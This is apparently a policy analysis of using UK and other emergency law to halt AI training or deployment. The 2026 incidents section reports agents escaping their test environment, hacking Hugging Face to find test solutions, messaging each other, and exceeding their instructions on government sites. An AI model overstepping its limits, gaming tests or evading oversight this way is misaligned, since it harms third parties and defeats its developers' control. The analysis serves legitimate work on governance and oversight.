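# Using general civil-emergency law to halt AI

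## What is general emergency law, and what would it take to halt AI with it?

General emergency law gives a government special powers in any kind of serious crisis, rather than only for one named hazard such as flooding or infectious disease. Emergency planners also call it all-hazards law. For example, when a snowstorm approaches, a US governor can declare a state of emergency, and for the next day or two can typically ban private cars from the roads, open public buildings as shelters and call out the National Guard. The legislature does not have to pass a law for that storm, and the governor could use the same statute a month later for a chemical spill. Once the roads are clear, the declaration and the driving ban end.

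States keep such laws because legislatures cannot list every disaster in advance and may not have time to pass a law when one strikes. A government that faces a catastrophe without legal powers will probably act anyway, so legislatures also prefer to set out the powers beforehand, with limits. One common limit is a last-resort test, under which ministers may use the powers only where ordinary law is too weak or too slow. Another is proportionality, which means that a measure may go no further than its aim justifies. Within those limits, a government can often make emergency regulations, which are temporary rules that have the force of law without going through the usual legislative process. The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 works this way.

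Whether such a law could stop an AI system depends on how lawyers can interpret its old, general wording. Here, a halt order means a binding government order to stop training an AI model, stop offering it to users, or switch off the computers that run it. Training is the computation that produces a model, and deployment is making the finished model available for use. The answers to four questions determine whether a given law could support a halt order.

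1. What triggers it? Every emergency law has a trigger condition, the thing that must be happening, or about to happen, before the government can use the powers. For AI nobody has agreed where that point lies. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when an AI system escaping human oversight should set off an emergency response.
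2. What does it let the government order? Some laws allow almost anything that an ordinary Act could do. Others contain a closed list (evacuate, requisition, ration), and a list drawn up with floods in mind may have no entry that fits a computer.
3. How long does it last? Most emergency measures carry a time limit, a date on which they lapse unless someone renews them.
4. Who can stop it? Usually a legislature can, through a vote to confirm, extend or end the measure, and so can a court, through judicial review, in which judges examine whether the government stayed within its legal powers.

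### The OpenAI incidents of 2026

These questions became practical in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by acting on a computer, step by step, instead of only answering in text. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an autonomous agent system that had spread through several of the company's internal clusters over a weekend and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. It reported the break-in to law enforcement but did not yet know whose model was responsible.

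Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. The company had been measuring how well its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no open internet access. The models escaped and searched Hugging Face's servers for the test's solutions. OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release, and to a lesser extent to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. (A press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), written a month earlier, attributes it to GPT-5.6 Sol alone.) Investigators from the evaluation group METR (2026) and the safety organisation Redwood Research, who worked inside OpenAI for six days,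 also describe a coordinated hack lasting several days.

For halt orders, the timing of the breach matters more than the technique. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. By 11 July the agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had gone public, and the company connected the two events only on 20 July. No government could have ordered a stop in those weeks, because none knew there was anything to stop. OpenAI had also failed to disclose an earlier episode in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki site, and confirmed it only after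 Reuters had reported it, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune.

A second incident, on 20 September, is more directly relevant to what it takes to stop an AI. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) summarises OpenAI's report. An agent in training found a gap in the network filtering and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

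OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. This was the second such halt in three months, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), and it came within hours of a separate disclosure that OpenAI agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites. Training had resumed by 23 October, with tighter security and no internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Control Room* has since described a system that halts the output of the company's research models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system works as described, most of the remaining delay comes from deciding whether to intervene, which is the part a legal power could affect.

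Neither incident shut a hospital or stopped a payment, and calling either one a national emergency would be a stretch. But they showed that agents can act outside their developer's control for days, and that the developer may be slow to notice or stop them. Both halts were voluntary, and if OpenAI had chosen to carry on, it is not obvious who could have made it stop. Legislators in Washington and London responded by proposing dedicated shutdown powers. Someone would still have to be willing to use them, and Condon quotes President Trump telling reporters in the same week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

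### Three kinds of halt order

An order to stop a training run binds the developer, whose staff start and monitor the run. If the developer rents its computers, officials could also send the order to the cloud company that owns them. The public would hardly notice, since nobody outside the developer is using the model yet. Officials may not know about the run for the same reason. The model behind most of the July break-in, for example, was internal to OpenAI.

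An order to withdraw a model binds the developer and every company that sells access to it. When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took two models offline in June 2026 after a US government order, it had to ask Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. But a withdrawal does not recover copies that others already hold. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without the developer's help. In July, Hugging Face analysed the attack by running an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. To halt such a model, a government would have to find and bind each person running it.

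An order to switch off a data centre binds the building's operator, who may know little about what its customers are computing. It is the least precise of the orders because it stops everything else on the same machines, possibly including the hospital records or payment systems that the government is trying to protect. It may also fail to stop the model. Large models run across data centres in many countries so that no single failure brings the service down, and the developer may not control all of them, as Stan notes from Bloomberg's reporting.

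A government can enforce all of these orders only against people and property within its reach. A country where nobody trains large models could block its own users' access to a model, but could do little to stop the model from being trained abroad.

### What else a government could use

A government's lawyers would usually look to ordinary regulatory powers before emergency law. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026), an article by the congressman behind one of the US shutdown bills, points out that American agencies already order contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars off the market. The European Commission has had a similar power over AI since 2 August 2026. *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose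 model. The United States has no federal framework for AI and relies on state laws and general-purpose statutes, Roll Call (2026) reported in July. The UK had no AI-specific legislation when the House of Lords Library briefed peers for a debate in January 2026.

General-purpose statutes can restrict AI more than one might expect. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any export or transfer of its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including to foreign nationals on its own staff (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to its *Redeploying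 Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter against the technique, and access returned the next day.

Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that less capable models could find the same software flaws, and that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments but should do so through a transparent process set out in statute. The Commerce Department never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the order's breadth unprecedented and identifies its likely basis as a 2018 export control law. That law lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. Lieu complains that Washington had to improvise with a trade instrument and had no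 option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown.

Ordinary law halted a deployment within hours, without anyone declaring an emergency. But this depended heavily on luck, because the letter covered foreign users, and a company able to tell them apart from Americans could have kept the models running at home. Export licensing is also poorly suited to stopping a training run, which need not involve exporting anything. And where an emergency statute can be used only as a last resort, a government that can take a model offline in an evening under trade law will find it harder to show that ordinary law is too slow.

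Constitutional crisis powers go further than ordinary law and general emergency law, often by shifting authority from the legislature to the executive or from regions to the centre. The constitution itself grants them for war, insurrection or the breakdown of the state, and most constitutions reserve them for threats to the state's existence. The remaining option is to pass a new Act within days. It can be written to fit the problem exactly, which avoids arguments about whether older laws cover AI. But the legislature must be able to meet and agree in time, and it may not. In September 2026, for example, one US senator, Rand Paul, blocked a shutdown bill when its sponsor introduced it.

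### Three test cases

How well emergency law compares with these alternatives depends on the crisis. Three invented cases cover the range.

In the live-incident case, agents built on one commercially available model have spread through the networks of several hospitals and a large payment processor. Surgeons are cancelling operations, and card payments are failing across the country. Investigators have identified the model, but its developer has not yet managed to contain the agents and is unwilling to cut off all its other customers while it keeps trying. Some of the computers involved are inside the country and some are abroad. Any of the halt orders might help, and the government needs one within hours. This is the easiest case for an emergency law because the harm is visible and under way. A law that could not support a halt here would be unlikely to support one in the other cases.

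In the warning case, credible testers say that a model due for release in three weeks could cause mass harm, but nothing has happened yet. Suppose the testers work for a government institute, have had proper access to the model, and believe it could let a small group disable a power grid. The developer disputes the finding and plans to release the model on schedule. The government wants to block the release and perhaps stop further training. Something close to this happened in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in its forthcoming model Astra, meaning the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI chose to expand its testing and slow the model's development, which the developer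 in the warning case refuses to do.

In the long-run case, many experts expect catastrophe within years if AI development continues, but nobody can specify the event or its date. No particular model is to blame, and no company has done anything its rivals have not. A useful order would have to cover the training of the most capable models by every developer within reach, and it might have to last for years. The government would also be acting on a disputed forecast. The House of Lords Library's briefing, written before the OpenAI incidents, reported that experts disagreed about when, if ever, AI systems that actively undermine human control would become a significant risk. The July break-in has weakened the sceptics' case, but a minister still could not cite a date for the catastrophe in an order.

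## Could UK ministers halt AI under the Civil Contingencies Act?

Ministers could probably use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to halt AI in the live-incident case. Part 2 of the Act lets them make emergency regulations within hours, without asking Parliament first, and the regulations can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament could. Part 2 does not mention computers, but it defines an emergency by the harm rather than the cause, so AI agents that stop hospitals from operating count just as a flood would. A halt order would be weakest against machines abroad, and judges might ask why ordinary law was not enough. No government has ever used Part 2, so the courts have not ruled on the limits of its powers. Lawyers would have to argue from the wording and from the government's own explanations of it.

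### Which harms count

Under section 19, an emergency is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment. War and terrorism also count if they threaten serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom. An AI incident that did not involve war or terrorism could not qualify on security grounds, so ministers would normally have to show a threat to human welfare. Section 19 lists eight ways such a threat can arise, and the list is exhaustive according to the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Explanatory Notes* (2004), which officials wrote.

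| Harm to human welfare | Does the live-incident case involve it? |
|---|---|
| Loss of life | Probably, if cancelled operations delay urgent treatment |
| Illness or injury | Yes, for the same reason |
| Homelessness | No |
| Damage to property | Doubtful, since corrupted files may not count as damaged property |
| Disruption to supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel | Arguably, because card payments are failing |
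| Disruption to a communication system | Only if the agents also bring down phone or data networks |
| Disruption to transport | No |
| Disruption to health services | Yes |

Any one of these is enough, even if it has not happened yet, provided the situation may cause it. The hospitals are the safest basis for the emergency, so a careful drafter would rely on them and mention the failed card payments as a further effect. The payments are a less secure basis because "supply of money" could mean cash in circulation rather than the systems that move money between accounts. Section 22 separately allows regulations to protect the activities of banks, but the Explanatory Notes caution that disruption to those activities is not necessarily an emergency.

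Part 2 of the Act also requires the damage to be serious across the UK, in one of its four nations, or in one of nine English regions. Part 1, which deals with local planning, is broader and covers serious damage in any "place" in the UK. An attack on one small hospital might not meet the Part 2 threshold, but cancelled surgery at several hospitals probably would, especially if payments were also failing nationwide.

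The list of eight harms leaves out much of what worries AI researchers. Stealing data, copying a model's weights or escaping a developer's control counts only if it leads to one of those harms. The July break-in at Hugging Face, where agents reached datasets and credentials, would probably not have qualified. A minister can add the disruption of a particular service, such as cloud computing, to the list, but both Houses must first approve a draft, so this would need to be done well before an attack. Section 19 covers events outside the UK, so agents running on foreign servers can still cause an emergency in the UK.

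### Who decides, and on what grounds

Section 21 sets the conditions. An emergency must have "occurred, is occurring or is about to occur", the new rules must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect or effect of it, and the need for them must be urgent. With surgeons cancelling operations, only necessity leaves much to argue about. (Whether a forecast can show that something is "about to occur" is a much harder question, but it does not arise here.)

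The government describes emergency regulations as a last resort, most recently in the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026), a consultation on whether the Act needs changing. That phrase does not appear in Part 2 of the Act, where the test is part of the necessity condition and is less strict. Even if another law could produce the same result, emergency regulations still count as necessary when using that law, or finding out whether it applies, would risk serious delay, or when it "might be insufficiently effective". For example, if government lawyers needed two days to decide whether an older statute covers data centres, the minister would not have to wait for their answer. But the Explanatory Notes record a presumption against emergency regulations where existing law is adequate, so a minister who never considered the alternatives would be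 vulnerable in court.

The King normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice by Order in Council, a formal order approved at a meeting of the Privy Council. If the delay in arranging an Order might cause serious damage or seriously obstruct efforts to prevent it, the Prime Minister, a Secretary of State or the Commissioners of the Treasury can make the regulations instead. The Home Secretary would usually take the lead, but the Explanatory Notes allow for another minister to do so when the emergency falls within one sector, so the Technology Secretary could sign an AI halt order.

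Whoever makes the regulations must put a statement at the front. It has to specify the nature of the emergency and declare that:

- the section 21 conditions are met;
- every provision is appropriate for dealing with the emergency, and its effect is in due proportion to the problem it addresses;
- the regulations are compatible with the rights protected by the Human Rights Act 1998;
- if a minister is acting alone, waiting for an Order in Council would have caused serious delay.

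The Explanatory Notes call the human rights part of this statement symbolic, but it also commits the minister to specific claims within hours. A company's lawyers can then test each claim against the evidence the minister had at the time.

The minister must also consult the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish authorities if the regulations affect them, but may skip this if the matter is too urgent. Failing to consult does not make the regulations invalid.

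### What the regulations may contain

Section 22 contains the Act's broadest powers. Regulations may include anything the person making them considers appropriate for dealing with an aspect or effect of the emergency. They may do whatever could be done by an Act of Parliament or under the royal prerogative (the executive powers that ministers exercise in the Crown's name). The section lists examples of what this allows. Ministers may requisition or confiscate property, with or without compensation, and may have it destroyed. They may also give orders orally, override existing legislation, and make disobedience an offence.

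The most useful example in section 22 for a halt order is the power to prohibit "other specified activities". It follows items on movement, public gatherings and travel, so a developer's lawyers might argue that it covers only similar activities. Even if they won that point, they would gain little, because the section's general power does not depend on the examples. If the list were closed, a halt order would have to fit one of the listed powers.

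Section 23 prohibits regulations from introducing conscription, banning strikes, changing criminal procedure, or amending Part 2 of the Act or the Human Rights Act. The government's legislative drafters advise that regulations also could not make substantive changes to other laws of constitutional significance. An order to stop running a model would clearly do none of these things.

The limits that matter for AI are proportionality and the cap on penalties. Each provision must be proportionate to the particular aspect of the emergency it targets, so in the live-incident case some halt orders would be much easier to defend than others. Withdrawing the model that the agents depend on would address the cause directly. Stopping the developer's training runs would not help the hospitals unless investigators could link one of those runs to the attack. Switching off a whole data centre might stop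 the agents, but it could also take down hospital records, and ministers would need to explain why they could not switch off only the machines running the model. They must also have regard to the need for Parliament and the higher courts to keep working, so they would have to check whose systems the data centre hosted.

### Parliament and the courts

Regulations can bind people as soon as the minister signs them. Suppose the minister signs them on 1 March and formally presents them to Parliament on 2 March. Both Houses must then approve them by the end of 8 March, or they lapse. Even if approved, the regulations last at most until the end of 30 March, because section 26 limits them to 30 days, starting with the day they were made. If either House is on a break that runs past 5 March, its Speaker must arrange a sitting by that date. Ministers can make new regulations when the old ones lapse,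 but how long a government could keep a halt going this way is a separate question.

Either House can therefore end a halt order in its first week by not approving it. After approval, both must agree to end it early. Parliament can normally only accept or reject regulations as a whole, but here both Houses can also amend the text. Members who thought a ban on the model throughout the UK went too far could limit it to the data centres serving the affected hospitals, without removing the government's power to act.

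When the regulations lapse, this does not reverse what officials have already done under them. If officials powered down a server in the first week, that remains lawful after Parliament rejects the regulations. The same would apply if they deleted the developer's only copy of a model's weights, so regulations lasting 30 days could authorise a permanent loss. A court reviewing the deletion would want strong evidence that disconnecting the machines was not enough.

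The courts can strike the regulations down. In an ordinary judicial review, a judge would ask whether the minister stayed within Part 2 and could reasonably have believed that its conditions were met. A human rights challenge can go further, because the judge decides whether the interference was proportionate, not only whether the minister's view was reasonable. Section 30 helps challengers by classing emergency regulations as subordinate legislation under the Human Rights Act, even when they amend an Act of Parliament. A court can quash subordinate legislation that breaches human rights, but if an Act of Parliament does so, the court can only declare the breach. The developer and the data centre operator would both probably rely on the right to peaceful enjoyment of possessions, which companies have as well as individuals.

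They could also ask a judge to suspend the order the same evening. While the hospitals were still in trouble, a judge would probably refuse, because a few days' delay could do some patients lasting harm, while the company could recover from the lost business. The challenge would be stronger if the model was still off once the hospitals were working again.

### A draft halt order

To see how the sections work together, suppose the model is called Larch and some of the computers that run it are in a data centre in west London. The emergency regulations might provide, in outline:

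1. From 6 pm today, nobody may knowingly run Larch, or a copy or modified version of it, on computers in the United Kingdom.
2. The Technology Secretary may direct the operator of the west London data centre, in writing or by telephone, to disconnect the machines running Larch and confirm within an hour that it has done so.
3. The developer must stop answering requests sent to Larch from the UK, wherever the machines that answer them are.
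4. If the operator does not comply, officials may enter the building and take control of the machines.
5. Investigators may run Larch on isolated machines, and the operator must keep its records for them.
6. Nobody may sue the operator for obeying.
7. Disobeying the regulations or a direction, or obstructing an official, is an offence.
8. The regulations cover the whole UK, require ministers to appoint coordinators, and end after 14 days.

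Clause 1 uses the power to prohibit specified activities. It has to cover modified versions, or the developer could make a small change and release Larch under another name. The word "knowingly" protects data centre operators who cannot see what their customers are computing. Proportionality is harder to show, because a UK-wide ban also cuts off customers who have nothing to do with the attack. The developer would say that it could block the attackers' accounts instead. In the live-incident case, ministers would have a good answer, because the developer has already tried and failed to contain the agents. But ministers would still need evidence that the agents depend on Larch. If the agents could switch to another company's model within minutes, banning Larch would achieve little, and a judge might doubt that the clause was appropriate.

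The direction in clause 2 is the strongest part of the order because it binds a company in the UK, concerns machines that officials can identify, and leaves the rest of the building running. Section 22 expressly allows oral directions, so it can be given before any paperwork is ready. The main risk is sending it to the wrong company. If a cloud provider rents space in the building, the building's operator may control the power and the doors but not know which machines run Larch. In that case, the direction should go to the cloud provider.

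Clause 3 is the weakest. Without it, the developer could keep the agents running by sending requests from British hospitals to machines in another country. But emergency regulations must specify the parts of the UK in which they have effect. Section 22 mentions the sea and seabed around the UK as places where regulations can apply, but not foreign territory. Government lawyers could say that clause 3 controls a service supplied to people in Britain, not the machines abroad. Even if a court agreed, ministers could do little to enforce it against a developer with no staff or property in the UK. It would be safer to order British network companies and the hospitals to block connections to Larch's servers. That order would apply only to organisations in the UK, where ministers could enforce it, although agents that connect through an intermediary might get round it.

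Clause 4 relies on the power to requisition property. The Act does not require compensation, but paying some would make the clause easier to defend as proportionate. Taking temporary control of specific machines is also easier to justify than keeping them. Clause 5 lets investigators study the model during the ban, so that the ban hinders the response less.

Clause 6 may help compliance more than it appears to, because an operator that disconnects a customer could face a large claim for breach of contract and might hesitate for that reason alone. Regulations can do what an Act could, so they can remove that liability in British courts, although the developer could still sue in California.

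Clause 8 includes a requirement better suited to an emergency such as a flood. Under section 24, emergency regulations must provide for a coordinator in each English region they cover, and one each for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. A UK-wide halt therefore needs twelve coordinators, most of whom would have little to do if the order concerned one building in London. Leaving them out would save work when the order is made, but would give anyone who later challenged it an easy argument. The minister chooses the 14-day limit, which is less than half the maximum and would help to show that the government took the powers for no longer than it expected to need them.

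### Would the penalty make a large company obey?

On a first reading of section 23, the penalties for breaking emergency regulations would not deter a large AI developer. The regulations can create only minor offences, which magistrates try in England and Wales and a sheriff without a jury tries in Scotland. The longest prison sentence is three months. The fine cannot exceed level 5 on the standard scale of fines, which the Sentencing Code sets at £5,000. The developer could treat that as a small cost of staying online.

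But the £5,000 limit no longer has this effect in England and Wales. On 12 March 2015, section 85 of the Legal Aid, Sentencing and Punishment of Offenders Act 2012 removed the upper limit from fines of £5,000 or more in magistrates' courts. It also changed powers to create offences, so a minister who could previously have set a maximum fine of £5,000 can now set a fine of any amount. The explanatory notes to the 2012 Act list "level 5 on the standard scale" as one of the phrases this covers. The *Fines on Summary Conviction Regulations 2015* kept limits for some existing offences, many of them customs offences, but their main provisions don't preserve the limit for a power worded like section 23's. The change is easy to miss because the wording of the Civil Contingencies Act has stayed the same. In Scotland and Northern Ireland the limit is still £5,000, so clause 7 would be a much weaker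 threat to data centres there than in England and Wales.

An unlimited fine may still come too late, because a prosecution could take months and the regulations would have lapsed long before the verdict. To secure compliance the same night, ministers would do better to address their directions to named managers as well as to the company, because managers can be imprisoned. Ministers could also give the High Court power to issue an injunction. Disobeying an injunction is contempt of court, with a maximum sentence of two years, although the company would object that this gets round the three-month limit in section 23. If these measures failed, officials could use clause 4 to disconnect the machines themselves.

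The west London operator would probably obey before it came to that. It has a business in Britain to protect and no particular stake in Larch, and clause 6 removes its main reason to hesitate. The developer has more to lose by obeying, and if its staff and assets are all abroad, neither a fine nor a prison sentence is much of a threat.

### Does existing law already suffice?

Under section 21, ministers would have to be ready to explain why existing law is not enough, and at present they would have a reasonable answer. The government designated data infrastructure as critical national infrastructure in September 2024 (UK Parliament, *Designation of UK Data Infrastructure as Critical National Infrastructure*, 2024), but that label does not itself let a minister order a data centre to do anything. In May 2026 a minister told MPs that existing rules cover AI systems "at the point of use", according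 to a Westminster Brief transcript, and pointed to new powers to regulate chatbots under the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Rules about the use of AI do little for hospitals harmed by a model they did not choose to use. The criminal law on hacking is aimed at people who break into computers, and in this case there may be nobody who intended a break-in.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still going through Parliament in the autumn, is a stronger alternative. It would let ministers order a regulated organisation whose systems are at risk of being compromised to do whatever national security requires, so long as the order is proportionate, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026). According to Westminster Brief, the Lords heard in July that regulated organisations would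 include data centres above a certain size. A direction under the Bill could therefore do much of what clause 2 does without a declaration of emergency.

On 19 October, the government tabled an amendment to the Bill meant to help it learn how AI security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a new clause giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Inspection could help identify a dangerous model sooner, but someone would still need the power to stop the model.

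If the Bill becomes law with its direction power intact, emergency regulations aimed at one large data centre will be harder to justify as necessary. They would still be useful where the Bill does not cover the developer or a smaller data centre, or where the threat is to patients and may not affect national security. Ministers could also argue that a direction "might be insufficiently effective" if it reached only some of the machines running the model.

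Some MPs think neither law is enough. In a Commons debate on 2 June, the Labour MP Alex Sobel said there was "no big red button to shut down a data centre", according to Westminster Brief's *Preparedness for National Emergencies* (2026). The Cabinet Office minister James Frith talked in reply about Britain's access to AI capabilities and did not mention the Civil Contingencies Act. Sobel was right that no statute is written for the purpose, but Part 2 could support the order in the live-incident case. The practical gap is larger than the legal one. Sobel's amendment on "last-resort" powers (2026) would require data centres to install shutdown equipment, set up secure channels for receiving the order, and hold regular exercises. Without these preparations, the operator in west London might receive a valid direction at 6 pm and spend the night working out which machines to disconnect. Ministers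 cannot use Part 2 to require them in ordinary times, because they can make emergency regulations only once an emergency has occurred, is under way or is about to begin.

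## Why have the UK's emergency powers never been used?

Ministers have left Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act unused because, in the crises since 2004, they have generally already had a more specific law or had time to pass one. The clearest example is the COVID-19 pandemic, which met the Act's definition of an emergency but which the government handled under other laws. The government's reasons for that choice are the best available guide to whether ministers would use Part 2 to halt an AI system.

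### The record since 1920

On 16 July 2026, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee questioned the Security Minister, Angela Eagle, and Roger Hargreaves, who runs the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that plans for emergencies. According to the committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), a transcript the witnesses had not yet had a chance to correct, Eagle did not think anyone had ever used the emergency powers "in this form", and Hargreaves agreed. He described the powers as descended from the Emergency Powers Act 1920, which had put the defence regulations of the First World War permanently on the statute book. Hargreaves has some stake in defending the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 because he helped create it. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 1 Public Hearing on 22 June 2023* (2023), the Inquiry's counsel calls him one of its prime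 architects.

Governments proclaimed a state of emergency under the 1920 Act twelve times between 1921 and 1973, always during industrial disputes. Five of the twelve came under Edward Heath, prime minister from 1970 to 1974. In 1926, the government renewed the General Strike emergency month after month. Ministers mostly wanted to keep food, fuel and transport moving after miners, dockers or railway workers had stopped work. A halt order would instead stop something that its owner wants to keep running, so these precedents are little guide to how a court would treat one.

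The last of those emergencies ended in early 1974, and no government has used general emergency powers in Great Britain since. The 1920 Act stayed in force for the next thirty years, so the stricter safeguards of 2004 cannot be the whole explanation. The Cabinet Office's explanation is that governments typically rely on emergency laws written for a particular sector, such as energy or water. Parliament has already examined whether those powers are proportionate, and the people who have to use or obey them know what they contain. The Cabinet Office also warns emergency planners not to assume that ministers will make Part 2 powers available.

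### The choice of law in 2020

*Coronavirus Legislative Responses in the UK* (Moosavian, Walker and Blick, 2021) points out that COVID-19 met the Part 2 definition in several ways, since it threatened life and health and disrupted health services. The MP David Davis told the Commons that the Speaker's lawyer considered the powers "absolutely appropriate" for the pandemic. The government used two other laws instead.

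The lockdowns in England rested on the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. Parliament had amended the Act in 2008, after the SARS epidemic, to let ministers make regulations against infectious disease. On 26 March 2020 the government used this power to close many businesses, ban gatherings and forbid people to leave home without a reasonable excuse.

The Coronavirus Act 2020, which had become law the day before, was mostly for other purposes, such as letting retired doctors and nurses return to work quickly, extending sick pay, moving court hearings online and postponing elections. The Institute for Government's *Government emergency powers and coronavirus* explains that existing public health law was too narrow for such changes. By mid-November 2020 ministers had made 294 sets of regulations about the pandemic, only 17 of them under the new Act.

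Ministers first used the 1984 Act against COVID-19 to detain and screen people who might be infected, and several senior lawyers doubted that it also allowed a lockdown of the healthy population. The Court of Appeal decided in December 2020 that it did. That ruling is somewhat reassuring for a government that relies on broad wording in a crisis, but it may be less useful for AI, because Parliament had amended the 1984 Act with epidemics in mind and nobody wrote Part 2 to deal with AI.

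Ministers gave several reasons for not using the 2004 Act:

- On 19 March 2020 Jacob Rees-Mogg, the Leader of the Commons, said that the government had known about the problem too early for it to count as an emergency. If ministers had time to introduce emergency legislation, he argued, they should do that instead.
- Four days later another minister, Penny Mordaunt, dismissed the Act's 30-day limit on regulations as too short.
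- In November Boris Johnson, the prime minister, said that the Act could be used only where no powers existed elsewhere, and that the 1984 Act already supplied them.
- In reply to Parliament's human rights committee, the government called the 2004 Act a last resort for times when Parliament could not pass even an accelerated bill.

Rees-Mogg's and Johnson's reasons do not fit together well, and neither man described the Act accurately. Rees-Mogg thought that the pandemic was not legally an emergency, but Moosavian and colleagues find no rule in the Act against foreseeable crises, and they ask why Part 1 would make public bodies plan for emergencies if a foreseen one could not qualify. Johnson objected that another law already dealt with the pandemic, but he left out the Act's exception for existing laws that may be too slow or too weak. The government gave a more defensible version in a reply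 to a committee published by UK Parliament, which says only that existing powers are always preferable where they exist, not that the law forbids the alternative.

### Did ministers want less scrutiny?

Whatever their motives, ministers chose laws that gave Parliament less control.

| Law | When Parliament votes | Can it change the text? | When the measure lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulations under the 2004 Act | Both Houses, within seven days | Yes | After 30 days at most |
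| Urgent regulations under the 1984 Act | Both Houses, within 28 days, not counting long breaks | No | After six months, for the first lockdown rules |
| Coronavirus Act 2020 | Both Houses passed it in seven days; the Commons alone then voted every six months | Only while it was a bill | After two years, unless ministers extended it |

Parliament had just begun a four-week break when the first lockdown rules for England took effect, and MPs did not debate them until 4 May. Under the 2004 Act, the Speakers of both Houses would have had to recall members within days. By mid-November, 41 sets of regulations had come into force before ministers formally presented them to Parliament, and the Speaker of the Commons had accused the government of showing "a total disregard for the House".

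Committees in both Houses objected to how the government legislated for the pandemic. In 2020 the Commons public administration committee suggested that the 2004 Act could have served as a stopgap while MPs examined the coronavirus bill properly. A Lords committee complained that the most far-reaching laws of the pandemic had come in as secondary legislation, often without prior approval. But the Lords Constitution Committee also saw the Act's preference for existing law as a "significant barrier" to using it, so not all the committees thought ministers had a free choice.

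Moosavian and colleagues go further and suggest that ministers wanted to avoid oversight. *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* (Mason, 2026) cites a similar argument, that politicians dislike admitting that a crisis may be beyond their control and dislike submitting to the Act's checks. That argument comes from an article by Clive Walker, one of Moosavian's co-authors, so it is not fully independent support. No minister has admitted to the motive, and there are more innocent explanations. One is that officials were already familiar with the 1984 Act from the first weeks of the outbreak. Another is that declaring an emergency brings political difficulties of its own, according to the Bennett School's *The history of emergency legislation and the COVID-19 crisis* (2020).

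Some experts with no reason to avoid scrutiny also preferred the laws that ministers chose. Professor Jeff King told a UK parliamentary committee that the Coronavirus Act had been necessary and that renewing its powers every month under the 2004 Act would have been untenable. An independent commission, in a report published by the Bingham Centre, wanted proper democratic oversight of emergency laws but concluded that the 2004 Act was not generally suitable for health emergencies. Ministers probably found lighter scrutiny convenient, but the evidence does not show that this was the deciding reason for their choice.

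In November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* proposed a way of using both kinds of law. It asked the government to consider using the 2004 Act as an interim framework until Parliament could pass a specific law. It also recommended that Parliament should normally approve major public health restrictions before they take effect, and that urgent exceptions should typically expire within two months. It stressed that the Cabinet has to examine decisions carefully when ministers make them without parliamentary scrutiny. The UK Government (2026) replied in March that it would examine the interim use of the Act in its review of the Act, due in 2027, but promised only to decide case by case whether Parliament would approve restrictions in advance.

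### Is Part 2 too weak for war?

Other critics think the Act gives ministers too little power. Mason argues that the limits in section 23, such as the bans on conscription and long prison sentences, would make Part 2 inadequate in a war with a major state. He wants the government to draft the missing powers now, putting as many as possible into a planned Defence Readiness Bill and the rest into a draft war powers bill that Parliament could debate as a crisis approached.

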